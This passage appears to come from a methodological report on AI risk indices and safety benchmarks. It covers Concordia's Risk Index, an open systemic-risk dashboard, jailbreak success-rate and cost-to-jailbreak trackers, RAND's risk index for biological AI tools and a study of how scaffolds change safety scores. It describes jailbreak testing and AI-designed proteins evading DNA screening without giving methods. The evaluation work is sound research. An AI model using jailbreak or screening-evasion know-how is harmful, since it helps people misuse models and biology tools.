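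The record Risk Index, the highest that any model has reached so far, rose over the year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The record can never fall, and a single badly protected model can raise it, so it can keep rising while many developers are improving. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept a low index in all four areas. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early on and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry.

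The 31% also doesn't show whether models became more capable or less safe. Suppose an index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety, c × (100 − s) / 100, with both scores out of 100. A model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 70 gets 18. The index rises 31% if capability alone rises to 78.6 or if safety alone drops to 60.7. Defenders may need to prepare for stronger attacks in the first case, while the developer needs to repair its safeguards in the second. Another formula would give different numbers, but the index would still be ambiguous.

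Concordia's separate scores suggest that capability accounted for much of the increase, because reasoning models had far higher Capability Scores than other models but roughly the same Safety Scores.

Later results are harder to compare with these. In May, Concordia announced its report for the first quarter of 2026 in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, under a headline about improved safeguards against misuse and stagnating safety against loss of control. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it reported in the newsletter that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If version 2.0 uses different benchmarks or a different formula, this increase isn't comparable with the 31% unless Concordia has recalculated the older models' scores.

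A severalfold increase in the index can also be small in absolute terms. Under the illustrative formula, if a model's safety score falls from 98 to 94, its index triples. The increase matters because the model now fails three times as often, but its index could still be among the lowest on the platform.

### An open pipeline for the EU's four risks

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, let the reader choose how much capability counts. Their Systemic Risk Index isn't an official EU tool, but it covers the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out. The group tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Each model gets a safety score s for each risk, and a slider on the dashboard sets the weight w of its capability c:

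Score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher score means a safer model. At w = 0 the score is s, and at w = 1 it is 100 − c, so the least capable model gets the highest safety score.

In an invented example, Model A is capable and well protected, with s = 90 and c = 70. Model B is weaker in both respects, with s = 70 and c = 40.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only (w = 0) | 90 | 70 | A |
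| Open pipeline, w = 0.3 | 65 | 67 | B |
| Open pipeline, w = 0.5 | 52 | 65 | B |
| Capability only (w = 1) | 30 | 60 | B |
| Ordinary weighted average, w = 0.3 | 72 | 67 | A |
| Capability × shortfall in safety (lower is safer) | 7 | 12 | A |

The models' ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.27, where both score 67. There is no reason in the test results to prefer a weight of 0.2 over 0.3, so someone who wanted model A to look safer could easily choose a weight that gave that result.

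The ranking also depends on the type of formula. With an ordinary weighted average, (1 − w)s + w(100 − c), model A stays ahead until w reaches 0.4.

The last row of the table differs more basically from the pipeline's formula because it multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety. Misuse generally requires both that the model can help and that its safeguards fail, and the product reflects this because it is zero if either factor is zero. The pipeline's formula instead lowers a model's score for either weakness alone. At w = 0.5, a model with perfect safeguards and a capability of 95 scores only 22, and so does a model that refuses almost nothing (s = 5) but has no capability. Lowering the first model's score makes sense for someone who expects its safeguards to fail eventually, but it's harder to see why the second should score so badly.

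Concordia also compares models without using weights. Its Risk Pareto Frontier consists of the models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Models A and B would both be on it, since A is more capable and B is less safe. A third model with s = 60 and c = 75 would remove both from the frontier, because it is more capable and less safe than either, and any sensible formula would rank it as the riskiest of the three. The frontier does not rank A against B, which is right if nobody can justify a weight.

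The capability figure c comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general ability. The formula uses the same figure for all four risks, so it misses a model's particular strength in any one of them. The score is also very sensitive to c near the top of the scale. Raising c from 90 to 95 halves 100 − c, and so has the same proportional effect on the score as raising it from 40 to 70. If Artificial Analysis moved to harder benchmarks, every c would probably fall, and every model would look safer at any weight above zero.

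### Average and worst-case safety

The dashboard also lets the reader choose between an average and a worst-case safety score. Emmerson and colleagues first give the model each item as published, but leave this result out of the score because the model may have seen the question in training. They then test five other versions of the item. Four are rewritten to vary features such as the wording and the framing, and the fifth is a longer scenario in which the request comes with invented documents, an earlier conversation and pressure to finish the task. The average score counts every response to these five versions. The worst-case score counts only the lowest-scoring response for each item and then averages across items.

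Switching from the average to the worst case lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. An attacker can rephrase a request until the model helps, so the worst case is more relevant to misuse. But part of the drop could come from chance. If a model responds safely 90% of the time, independently of the wording, its average is 90, but it responds safely to all five versions of an item only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), a drop of 31 points even though no version is harder than the others. Real responses to versions of one request probably resemble each other, which would make the drop from chance smaller. Running each version several times would show how much of the drop comes from the rewording.

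Rewriting an item can also change what it tests. In a blind check of a sample, a human rater judged that 83% of the rewritten versions kept the original harm, with the lowest share in manipulation. If a rewritten request has become harmless, a model that answers it may lose points for behaving sensibly, and the worst-case score picks out such cases. The grading seems fairly sound, since the two AI models that marked responses with no fixed right answer agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

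The dashboard also averages the four risks into an overall grade. In the results that Emmerson and colleagues report, xAI and Z.ai have nearly the same grade (59.6 and 59.3), but xAI is ten points ahead on cyber offence (71.2 against 61.1), while Z.ai is five points ahead on loss of control and seven ahead on manipulation. The overall grade is therefore almost useless to someone worried about cyberattacks. These figures also combine each company's models, so they can hide a badly protected model if the company also has a well-protected one.

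### When a new model changes the old scores

In the open pipeline, adding a model to the dashboard leaves the safety scores of the others alone. Composite scores often don't have this property. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and includes a composite ranking of general capability, drawn from benchmarks in coding, reasoning, mathematics and other subjects. A common way to put such different results on one scale is min-max normalisation:

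x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The worst model on each benchmark gets 0 and the best gets 1. If three models score 40, 60 and 80, their normalised scores are 0, 0.50 and 1. If a fourth model then scores 100, the model with 60 drops to 0.33 and the one with 80 to 0.67, even though neither model has changed.

Leaving a model out of the comparison doesn't change the order of the others on a single benchmark, but it can change their order on a composite of several. In the laboratory's own data, Claude Sonnet 4 (without extended reasoning) scored 52.7 on GAIA, which tests tasks that need tools such as a web browser, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.4. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, Claude scored 27.7 and Gemini 44.6. Averaging the two normalised results gives Claude 0.629 and Gemini 0.626. Without OpenAI's o4-mini in the comparison, Gemini leads by 0.749 to 0.707. This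 is because o4-mini had by far the best USACO score, so including it widens that benchmark's range and reduces Gemini's normalised lead there.

The method also gives benchmarks unequal weights that no one chose. In the laboratory's results, scores range from 72.0 to 98.2 on HumanEval and from 6.7 to 86.7 on the mathematics test AIME 2024. A percentage point on HumanEval therefore counts about three times as much as one on AIME. The weakest model in the set, an 8-billion-parameter Llama from Meta, has the lowest score on both, so dropping this one small, outdated model would change the relative weight of programming and mathematics.

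Normalising the capability part in this way would be a serious fault in an index meant to track risk over time. The release of a stronger model would lower the risk index of every older model, and a government might conclude that the older models had become less dangerous. Fixing the minimum and maximum in advance avoids the problem, much as the EU study's formula keeps its averages fixed. New models may eventually exceed the maximum, but the builders can then publish a new edition and recalculate the old scores.

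### Open-weight models

The combined score is least informative for models whose parameters anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model to stop it refusing, and a novice who can't do this can use an altered copy if someone else has posted one. The filters a company runs around its own service don't apply to copies on other people's computers. The safety score therefore describes the model as released rather than the version an attacker would choose.

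Suppose model A is open-weight and someone reduces its safety score from 90 to 10. Under the rule that multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety, its risk rises from 7 to 63, and it goes from being safer than model B to five times as risky. Concordia found open-weight and proprietary models generally similar in capability and safety. That fairly describes how the models behave as released, but similar Safety Scores don't mean similar protection, because a company can repair a closed model's safeguards or block a user, and can do neither with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

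Testing a version with its safeguards stripped would give a more realistic s, but the open pipeline's formula wouldn't work well with that value. At w = 0.5, a model with s = 1 and c = 10 scores 9.5, and one with s = 1 and c = 70 scores 5.5. Both scores are very poor, although the first model could do very little damage. Once the safeguards are gone, the models differ almost only in capability, so w should be close to 1. For a closed model with strong safeguards, a much lower w is reasonable. No single value of w suits a leaderboard that includes both kinds of model.

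Removing dangerous material from the training data can provide some protection that lasts after a download, because the model may never learn the material and a new owner would have to teach it to the model. This protection shows up mainly as a lower capability score in the relevant field. A general measure such as the pipeline's c could fail to reflect it at all, because removing a few texts on pathogens would hardly affect a model's results in mathematics or programming.

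### The case for one figure, and trackers that do without it

A combined figure can be useful because few officials or journalists have time to read 19 sets of results, and because either kind of score can mislead by itself. A weak model looks alarming on a refusal test if it answers every harmful question, and a strong model looks alarming on a capability test even if its safeguards are excellent. An index can show which models are both capable and poorly protected, and publishing the formula at least lets others criticise the weights.

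In the open pipeline's user study, Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and then rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small, and nobody tested whether the volunteers were right. Still, the result fits the usual worry that people grasp a single figure more readily than its limits. Like the EU study's index, a combined index seems reasonable for choosing which models to examine first, provided its makers publish its components. Using it to decide whether to release a model, or whether a safeguard is adequate, would be a mistake.

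Several trackers report capability and safeguards separately, as CAISI did when it measured GLM-5.2's refusals apart from its abilities. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks whose questions are private. Its main page lists results by benchmark. The biological and chemical benchmarks measure how often a jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate was 2.9% in biology and 1.4% in chemistry. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, it was 6.2% in biology and 5.7% in chemistry.

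These rates are for a single attempt. If attempts succeeded independently, the chance that at least one in ten would break the biological safeguards would be about 25% for Astra and about 47% for Neon. The true figures could be higher because real attackers learn from their failures, although a company that notices repeated attempts can block the account. A break also doesn't show that the model's answer would help someone build a weapon. These two benchmarks therefore don't measure biological or chemical ability, although Gray Swan describes the tracker as testing for "harmful capabilities".

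*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Officials can apply a cost to a decision more easily than a score out of 100, because they can compare it with what a criminal group could afford. The cost still needs to be read alongside a capability result, since a cheap jailbreak may not matter much if the model has little knowledge of pathogens.

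Other organisations separate the results to different degrees. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduces a dashboard with separate leaderboards for text abilities, vision and risk. The risk leaderboard condenses six tests into one index, but readers can see it next to the capability rankings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives capability trends by domain and assesses safeguards separately.

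Shanghai AI Lab places models in a green, yellow or red zone for each area of risk. Green allows routine use with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger protections and controlled use, and red means suspending development or deployment. In July 2025 no model had reached red in any area, and none had reached yellow for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in yellow for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory said it couldn't rule out yellow for most models. An average across the areas would have hidden that uncertainty. The zones also lose detail, since a model just inside yellow gets the same rating as one close to red. But unlike a Risk Index of 18 or a grade of C+, each zone specifies what to do next.

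## An expert-scored risk index for biological AI tools

Language models can all attempt the same written questions, but many AI systems for biology don't answer written questions. They learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and each typically does one kind of job, such as designing a protein that binds to a target or predicting the effect of a mutation. Researchers mostly use these tools to develop medicines and vaccines, but some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

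The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools uses expert judgement to rate these tools and identify those that most need closer examination. Webster, Moulange and colleagues published it in September 2025 for RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

### From 1,131 tools to 57

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of seminar slides by one of the index's authors, outlines the method. The team divided the field into eight categories:

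- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- viral vector design (viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells)
- genetic modification and genome design
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- pathogen property prediction
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

A literature search produced 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The team shortlisted 367 tools with "potential frontier capabilities" and chose 57 to assess. It selected for a range of tasks within each category, a variety of tool types and architectures, and different capabilities relevant to misuse, rather than simply taking the 57 best.

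The experts then considered each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, and its maturity and availability. The capabilities of concern depend on the category, since a protein designer and a pathogen predictor could contribute to harm in different ways. According to Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, the index rates the risk of these capabilities from "very low" to "critical". A composite score then places each tool in one of three groups:

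| Rating | Tools | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern, action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, with a case-by-case follow-up |
| Green | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

Several Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

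The index doesn't name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a weekend hackathon paper, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping attackers. That seems sensible, but it makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check. Manlangit and colleagues had to build a substitute list of protein engineering tools from Epoch AI's data, which they acknowledge leaves out influential tools such as ProteinMPNN. They chose protein engineering because the index lists more items needing immediate action in that category than in any other.

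### One invented tool, three colours

The tool in this example is invented, and so are the rules for turning its ratings into a colour, because Zakaria's slides don't include the real ones. The tool predicts which mutations would help a virus escape existing immunity, so that vaccine developers can prepare for them. The team finds it in a literature search, classifies it under pathogen property prediction, and includes it in the final set because no other finalist does quite the same job.

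Suppose the experts rate a tool's capability and availability, each from 1 to 5. A combined score of at least 4 is Red, and one of at least 3 but below 4 is Amber. The tool gets 5 for capability but 2 for availability, because its developers allow only approved researchers to use it.

| Case | Capability | Availability | Average | Lower of the two | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved researchers only | 5 | 2 | 3.5, Amber | 2, Green | 5, Red |
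| Free to download | 5 | 5 | 5, Red | 5, Red | 5, Red |
| Approved researchers only, stricter rater | 3 | 2 | 2.5, Green | 2, Green | 3, Amber |

The same ratings can give the restricted tool any of the three colours, depending on how the index combines them. Taking the lower rating makes sense if the index is meant to describe today's danger, because an attacker needs both a capable tool and access to it. Taking the higher rating makes sense for a government that expects the tool to leak or its developers to release it, because nobody can recall a tool once people have downloaded it.

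Recalculating every tool's colour under several reasonable rules would show how much this choice matters. If the same 13 tools stay Red, the rule hardly matters, but if half of them turn Amber, the Red list depends heavily on a choice that the experts' ratings can't settle.

One of the index's main findings is that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, but the index also counts availability. If openness raises a tool's score, open tools will be over-represented in the Red group even if they are no more capable than closed ones. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also counts accessibility in its risk tiers for biological AI, but presents them as a guide for coordinating governance, not as a validated scoring system.

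### Why experts rate the tools instead of testing them

Item response theory can compare two models that took different tests, but only if the tests share some tasks or other models link them by taking both. A tool that designs proteins and a tool that predicts which animals a virus can infect have no task in common, and there may be no third tool that can do both. In that case, the two tools can't be put on a common scale. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* describes the lack of reliable benchmarks across these tools as a problem for both developers and security experts.

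Computing power wouldn't work as a substitute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The biology models whose training compute is known used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations, all below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for general-purpose models. Epoch AI also thinks that data availability and quality limit these models more than computing power does.

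Direct tests can be dangerous too. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that using a tool to design a new virus and then testing the virus's virulence would probably be too dangerous and too costly. It suggests that governments start by regularly surveying the literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities. Hanke and colleagues add that some evaluations would need laboratory work with safe substitute organisms, which is difficult for the academic groups that build most of the tools.

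Expert judgement is also better suited to these tools than to general-purpose models, which can develop dangerous abilities that nobody planned. Developers usually build a biological tool for a particular purpose and describe that purpose in a paper. Hanke and colleagues give the example of EVEscape, a tool for predicting viral mutations that evade immune responses. An expert can recognise its potential for misuse without running it. This is harder with biological foundation models, which learn from broad data and can serve many purposes.

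Some tools within the same category can still be compared by measurement. If several tools predict the effects of mutations, researchers can check their predictions against existing laboratory results, which is roughly what *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* recommends. This would show which tool predicts best, but someone would still have to judge whether an excellent mutation predictor is more dangerous than a mediocre genome designer. Expert scoring therefore seems unavoidable for any index that covers all eight categories.

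### Whether the experts agree, and whether they are right

When an expert's rating takes the place of a test result, a second qualified expert should be able to give the same tool roughly the same rating. The simplest check is the share of tools on which two independent raters agree, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tools on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters each label 13 tools Red, 15 Amber and 29 Green, as in the index. If they assigned the labels at random, they would agree on about 38% of the tools. If they agree on 43 of the 57, or 75%, kappa is (0.754 − 0.380) / (1 − 0.380), or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

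The overall percentages can hide disagreement. Two raters could each label 23% of the tools Red but agree on only nine of them. The share of Red tools would then be 16% if both raters must label a tool Red, and 30% if one is enough. A government that wants to know how common dangerous tools are might accept that range, but one that plans to restrict particular tools needs to know about the eight on which the raters disagree.

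This check works only if the raters work separately. If they discuss a tool and settle on one rating, the result may well be better, but it no longer shows how far apart they started. The choice of experts also matters. Del Castello and Willis used a related method in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion* (2025), and they recommend consulting a broader variety of experts in future. Del Castello also co-wrote the index.

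Experts can also agree and be wrong, especially if they all rely on the same papers. Zakaria cites Microsoft researchers who showed that AI-generated protein sequences could get past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. Hanke and colleagues report that developers could patch the software, and that the redesigned proteins weren't active enough in laboratory tests. An expert who knew only the first result might reasonably give such a tool a higher rating than one who knew all three.

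Comparing ratings with measured performance would be a better test of accuracy, but few measurements exist. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database, about 28, have a reported risk-related evaluation. General-purpose language models account for 68% of these, leaving about nine others. The existing measurements give some reason for caution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that biological foundation models still struggle with unfamiliar cases, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Predicting those effects is close to the ability that RAND highlights in several Red tools. But purpose-built tools do better than large foundation models on specific tasks, and outsiders can't tell which kind the Red tools are without their names.

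The training data could provide a more objective check. Hanke and colleagues describe a proposed system of Biosecurity Data Levels, which sorts datasets from 0 to 4 by how much they could contribute to a model's dangerous abilities. It takes less judgement to establish whether a developer used a level 4 dataset than to decide whether a capability is "high" or "critical". If a tool trained only on level 0 data received a Red rating, the experts should probably review that rating.

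Even an accurate rating of a tool doesn't measure the chance of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that assessments should cover the whole chain of steps to harm, including access to materials, laboratory facilities and specialised skills. The index takes some account of this chain in its "risk chain mapping" step. Still, a Red rating is better evidence that a tool deserves testing than that its release will lead to harm.

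### Where the 23% figure comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by researchers with the backing of more than 30 countries, cites a study in which 23% of the "highest-performing" biological tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The study is almost certainly the Global Risk Index, because the index's counts give the same percentages (13 of 57 tools is 22.8%, and 8 of those 13 is 61.5%). The October update to an earlier edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had already used the index's chart of the growing number of tools.

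The team selected the finalists partly for variety, although "highest-performing" suggests that someone measured the tools' performance and took the best. Selecting for variety can change the percentage a lot. Suppose that in a field of 100 tools, 90 perform one of seven harmless tasks and ten perform one of three dangerous tasks. Picking one tool for each task gives ten tools, three of them dangerous, so the sample is 30% dangerous although the field is only 10% dangerous. This method is useful for finding the kinds of danger that exist, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are.

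The usual margin of error for 13 out of 57, about 11 percentage points either way, doesn't apply here because it assumes a random sample. The 13 Red tools make up 1.1% of the 1,131, but the true share could be higher because the experts didn't rate the other 1,074.

Later summaries leave out more of the detail. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) repeats both percentages without mentioning that they come from 57 tools. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary for the think tank BISI, Fattahi (2026) writes that 23% of high-performing tools have "misuse potential" rather than high misuse potential. A reader could conclude that the other 77% have none, although the index put 15 of them in Amber.

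Hanke and colleagues instead conclude from the index that most biological models so far pose no substantial risks, which is easier to defend. The index team looked for advanced tools with a range of misuse-relevant capabilities, so if about half of these need no immediate action, the share among ordinary tools is probably higher.

### The Risk Index Observatory and its calculator

Most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research, so a one-off index soon becomes outdated. RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to rate new tools as they appear. Zakaria presented the plan in January 2026, and RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page lists the project under 1 June 2026. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get more detailed assessments.

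RAND eventually wants to find new tools through automated searches and have a specialised language model read their technical descriptions and help decide which ones experts should review. Epoch AI has already shown that part of this is feasible. It adapted the index's categories, used language models to sort through roughly 34,000 candidate papers and extracted details of 1,124 models with AI assistance alone. But Epoch AI was mostly collecting facts, such as whether a model's parameters are public, and judging the potential for misuse is harder to automate. RAND could check for missed dangers by sending experts a random sample of the tools that the language model classifies as low-risk.

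If AI agents become good at using biological tools, the observatory's experts may also need to raise a tool's rating even though its developers haven't changed it. A tool that only a specialist could operate may become more dangerous when an agent can run it for a novice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may reduce the expertise needed. RAND has tested whether seven leading agents could choose a suitable tool for a task, and has studied how they handled EVEscape and another model, ESM3.

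RAND also plans a calculator where developers can enter their tool's characteristics and release plans and receive a "calibrated self-assessment of risk" with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Developers know their tools better than outside experts do, but they may know less about biosecurity, and they have an interest in a low score. Their answers are less likely to be biased if the questions are specific, such as "does the training data include viruses that infect humans?", rather than general, such as "how dangerous is this tool?"

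Webster and colleagues want developers and funders to use the index's rubrics before they fund or build a tool. Hanke and colleagues support early review but point out that the rubrics were designed for finished tools and that no one has yet explored using them at this stage. A funder can know what a proposed tool is for but not how well it will work, so a rating at that stage is partly a forecast.

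Before anyone relies on self-assessments, RAND could ask developers and independent experts to rate the same tools without seeing each other's answers. If developers consistently gave lower ratings, RAND could adjust for the difference or rewrite the questions that caused it. Until then, RAND is right to set the condition that the calculator won't function as a safety certificate, and funders and journals would do well to respect it.

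## An experiment on how scaffolds and question formats change safety scores

Most safety benchmarks ask a model a question directly and grade its reply. Companies often sell the same model inside a scaffold that makes it reason in steps, criticise its own work or split a job among several copies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores stay the same when a model runs inside a scaffold.

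The experiment measures safety behaviour, such as bias and flattery. Gringras left out dangerous capability because the tests could reveal new methods of attack. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a cyber or biology benchmark, but the same design can be used there, since anyone can hold the model and the questions fixed and change one part of the test configuration. Two of the faults it uncovered also apply to such benchmarks: a scaffold can keep part of the question from the model, and a question's format can change how easy it is to answer.

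### Six models in four set-ups

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. They took four benchmarks with 2,617 cases in total:

- BBQ (800 cases) has short passages about people from different social groups. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the safe response to those is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA (817 cases) has multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include common misconceptions.
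- A sycophancy test (500 cases) puts social pressure on the model to agree with a user's opinion.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 cases together) mix 375 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, with 125 that the model should refuse.

Every model faced every case in four configurations, which makes 62,808 observations:

1. With direct access, the model receives the question in a single call and answers it.
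2. In ReAct, the model writes down a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats this up to five times. Its only tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt.
3. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer. A second copy, told to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, criticises the draft, and the first copy can revise it up to twice.
4. In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, and separate calls answer them. A final call receives those answers along with the original question and gives the final response.

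Gringras registered the hypotheses and statistical analysis before collecting the data, and listed later departures from the plan. A program graded about 81% of the responses by reading off the chosen letter. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the refusal cases, seeing each response without traces of the scaffold or the name of the model that wrote it. Without this blinding, the judge might have recognised an elaborate scaffold and graded its output more kindly. Opus 4.6 regraded a sample of 3,451 records and agreed with Gemini on 95% of them. An earlier grader that searched for keywords agreed with Gemini much less (a kappa of 0.35) and would have reversed two of the study's secondary findings.

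The paper appeared in March 2026, and a revision in October changed several results. Gringras removed Gemini's sycophancy answers because they had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. After this and other exclusions, 60,112 observations remained.

### What "practically equivalent" means

A study can find no significant difference between two set-ups simply because it has too little data. Gringras therefore also used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that a difference is small. The registered margin was two percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference that might change a deployment decision. A scaffold passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies between −2 and +2 percentage points.

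The revised results, in percentage points compared with direct access, are:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On the pooled data, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold probably both lower safety slightly, but by less than the registered margin for a meaningful change. Their 95% intervals run from −1.2 to −0.2 points and from −1.5 to −0.2 points, respectively. Map-reduce falls far outside the margin, with an interval of −8.1 to −6.4 points. Its 7.3-point drop means about one extra failure in every 14 cases (1 / 0.073).

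The multi-agent scaffold passed the pooled test, but its critic lowered BBQ scores nearly as much as map-reduce did, and a gain on TruthfulQA offset most of that loss. If the study had included 1,600 BBQ cases instead of 800, with the same effect on each benchmark, the pooled figure would have been about −2.4 and the scaffold would have failed. On individual benchmarks, only four of the eight comparisons for these two scaffolds meet the standard.

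The critic's instructions may explain this pattern. In a separate trial, Gringras kept the same sequence of four calls and changed only the wording. Forceful instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). The models became too cautious, choosing "unknown" 31.6% of the time even when the passage contained the answer, compared with 9.4% under direct access. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by up to 18.7 points. A name like "multi-agent" therefore isn't enough to predict a configuration's effect, so evaluators need to publish the prompts too.

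Averages across models also obscure large differences. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama's from 11.0% to 29.8%, so the pooled effect was close to zero. Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, it lowered DeepSeek's score by 23.1 points, Opus's by 14.7 and Llama's by only 1.0. Part of Opus's drop came from the scoring program, which counted responses with no readable answer as unsafe. These made up 5.7% of Opus's responses under map-reduce, and leaving them out reduces the drop to 10.7 points.

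Opus also helped to build the software that tested it. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect shrinks to −5.6 points but remains clear.

### The missing answer options

Suppose a BBQ passage describes two diners, one of whom left without paying, but doesn't reveal which. The answer options are the two diners and "not enough information". Map-reduce might turn this into a sub-question such as "Who seems more likely to have left without paying?" The call that answers it isn't given the third option, so it may pick a diner. The final call is given all three options, but it is also given the earlier call's confident answer.

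Gringras traced 450 cases through the scaffold and found that the answer options reached at most 4% of the calls that worked on sub-questions. The next step was to pass the options to every call and see how much of the loss disappeared. The March version reports these safety rates:

| Model | Direct access | Map-reduce with options | Map-reduce without options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
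| Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 89% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 74.5% | 61.5% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 65.5% | 45.9% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 73.5% | 67.7% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.3% | 66.0% | 69.3% | none |

For Opus, map-reduce lowered the score by 14 points, and restoring the options recovered 12.5 of them, or 89%. The statement that dropped options account for 40% to 89% of the loss comes from calculations like this for four separate models on BBQ and TruthfulQA. The October range is almost the same, at 40% to 91%. The estimates are rough, with an interval of 20% to 58% for GPT-5.2. Gringras now says that the pooled loss of 7.3 points can't be divided this way, because the pool also includes benchmarks on which nobody tried restoring the options.

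The explanation also fits a small test of LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building scaffolds. LangChain's version of map-reduce shows every worker the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 points with the study's. So the drop comes partly from how the study built map-reduce, which developers can fix easily.

The difference that remains after the options are restored may come from the splitting itself, because a worker that sees only a fragment can miss something that matters to the whole. Splitting can also distort capability tests. If a scaffold splits up a hacking task and doesn't pass on a file name, the model fails and looks less capable than it is. Evaluators can catch this by reading the input to each model call.

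### The same questions with and without options

Gringras then wrote 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and gave both versions to five of the models. BBQ's multiple-choice rate and shift are the October figures, and its open-ended rate follows from them.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
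| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.1% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The three safety scores rise by roughly 5 to 20 points when the questions are asked without answer options. A multiple-choice sycophancy question includes the flattering answer, and a TruthfulQA question includes the misconception, so the model only has to pick it. In open-ended form, the model would have to come up with the bad answer itself. On MMLU, the options help the model instead, because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge could therefore overstate what a model can supply without options.

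Format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 leads the multiple-choice sycophancy test with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus leads the open-ended version with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

These shifts mix the effect of the format with the effect of the grader, because a program marks the letters and Gemini 3 Flash marks the open answers. If Gemini were generally lenient, scores on the control questions should have risen too, and they didn't. But each benchmark had its own marking instructions, so Gemini could still have been lenient on some of them. Grading by people who don't know where the answers came from would be better evidence. In the March version, the BBQ shift was 16.2 points, more than three times the current figure, which is another reason for caution.

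### The generalisability coefficient

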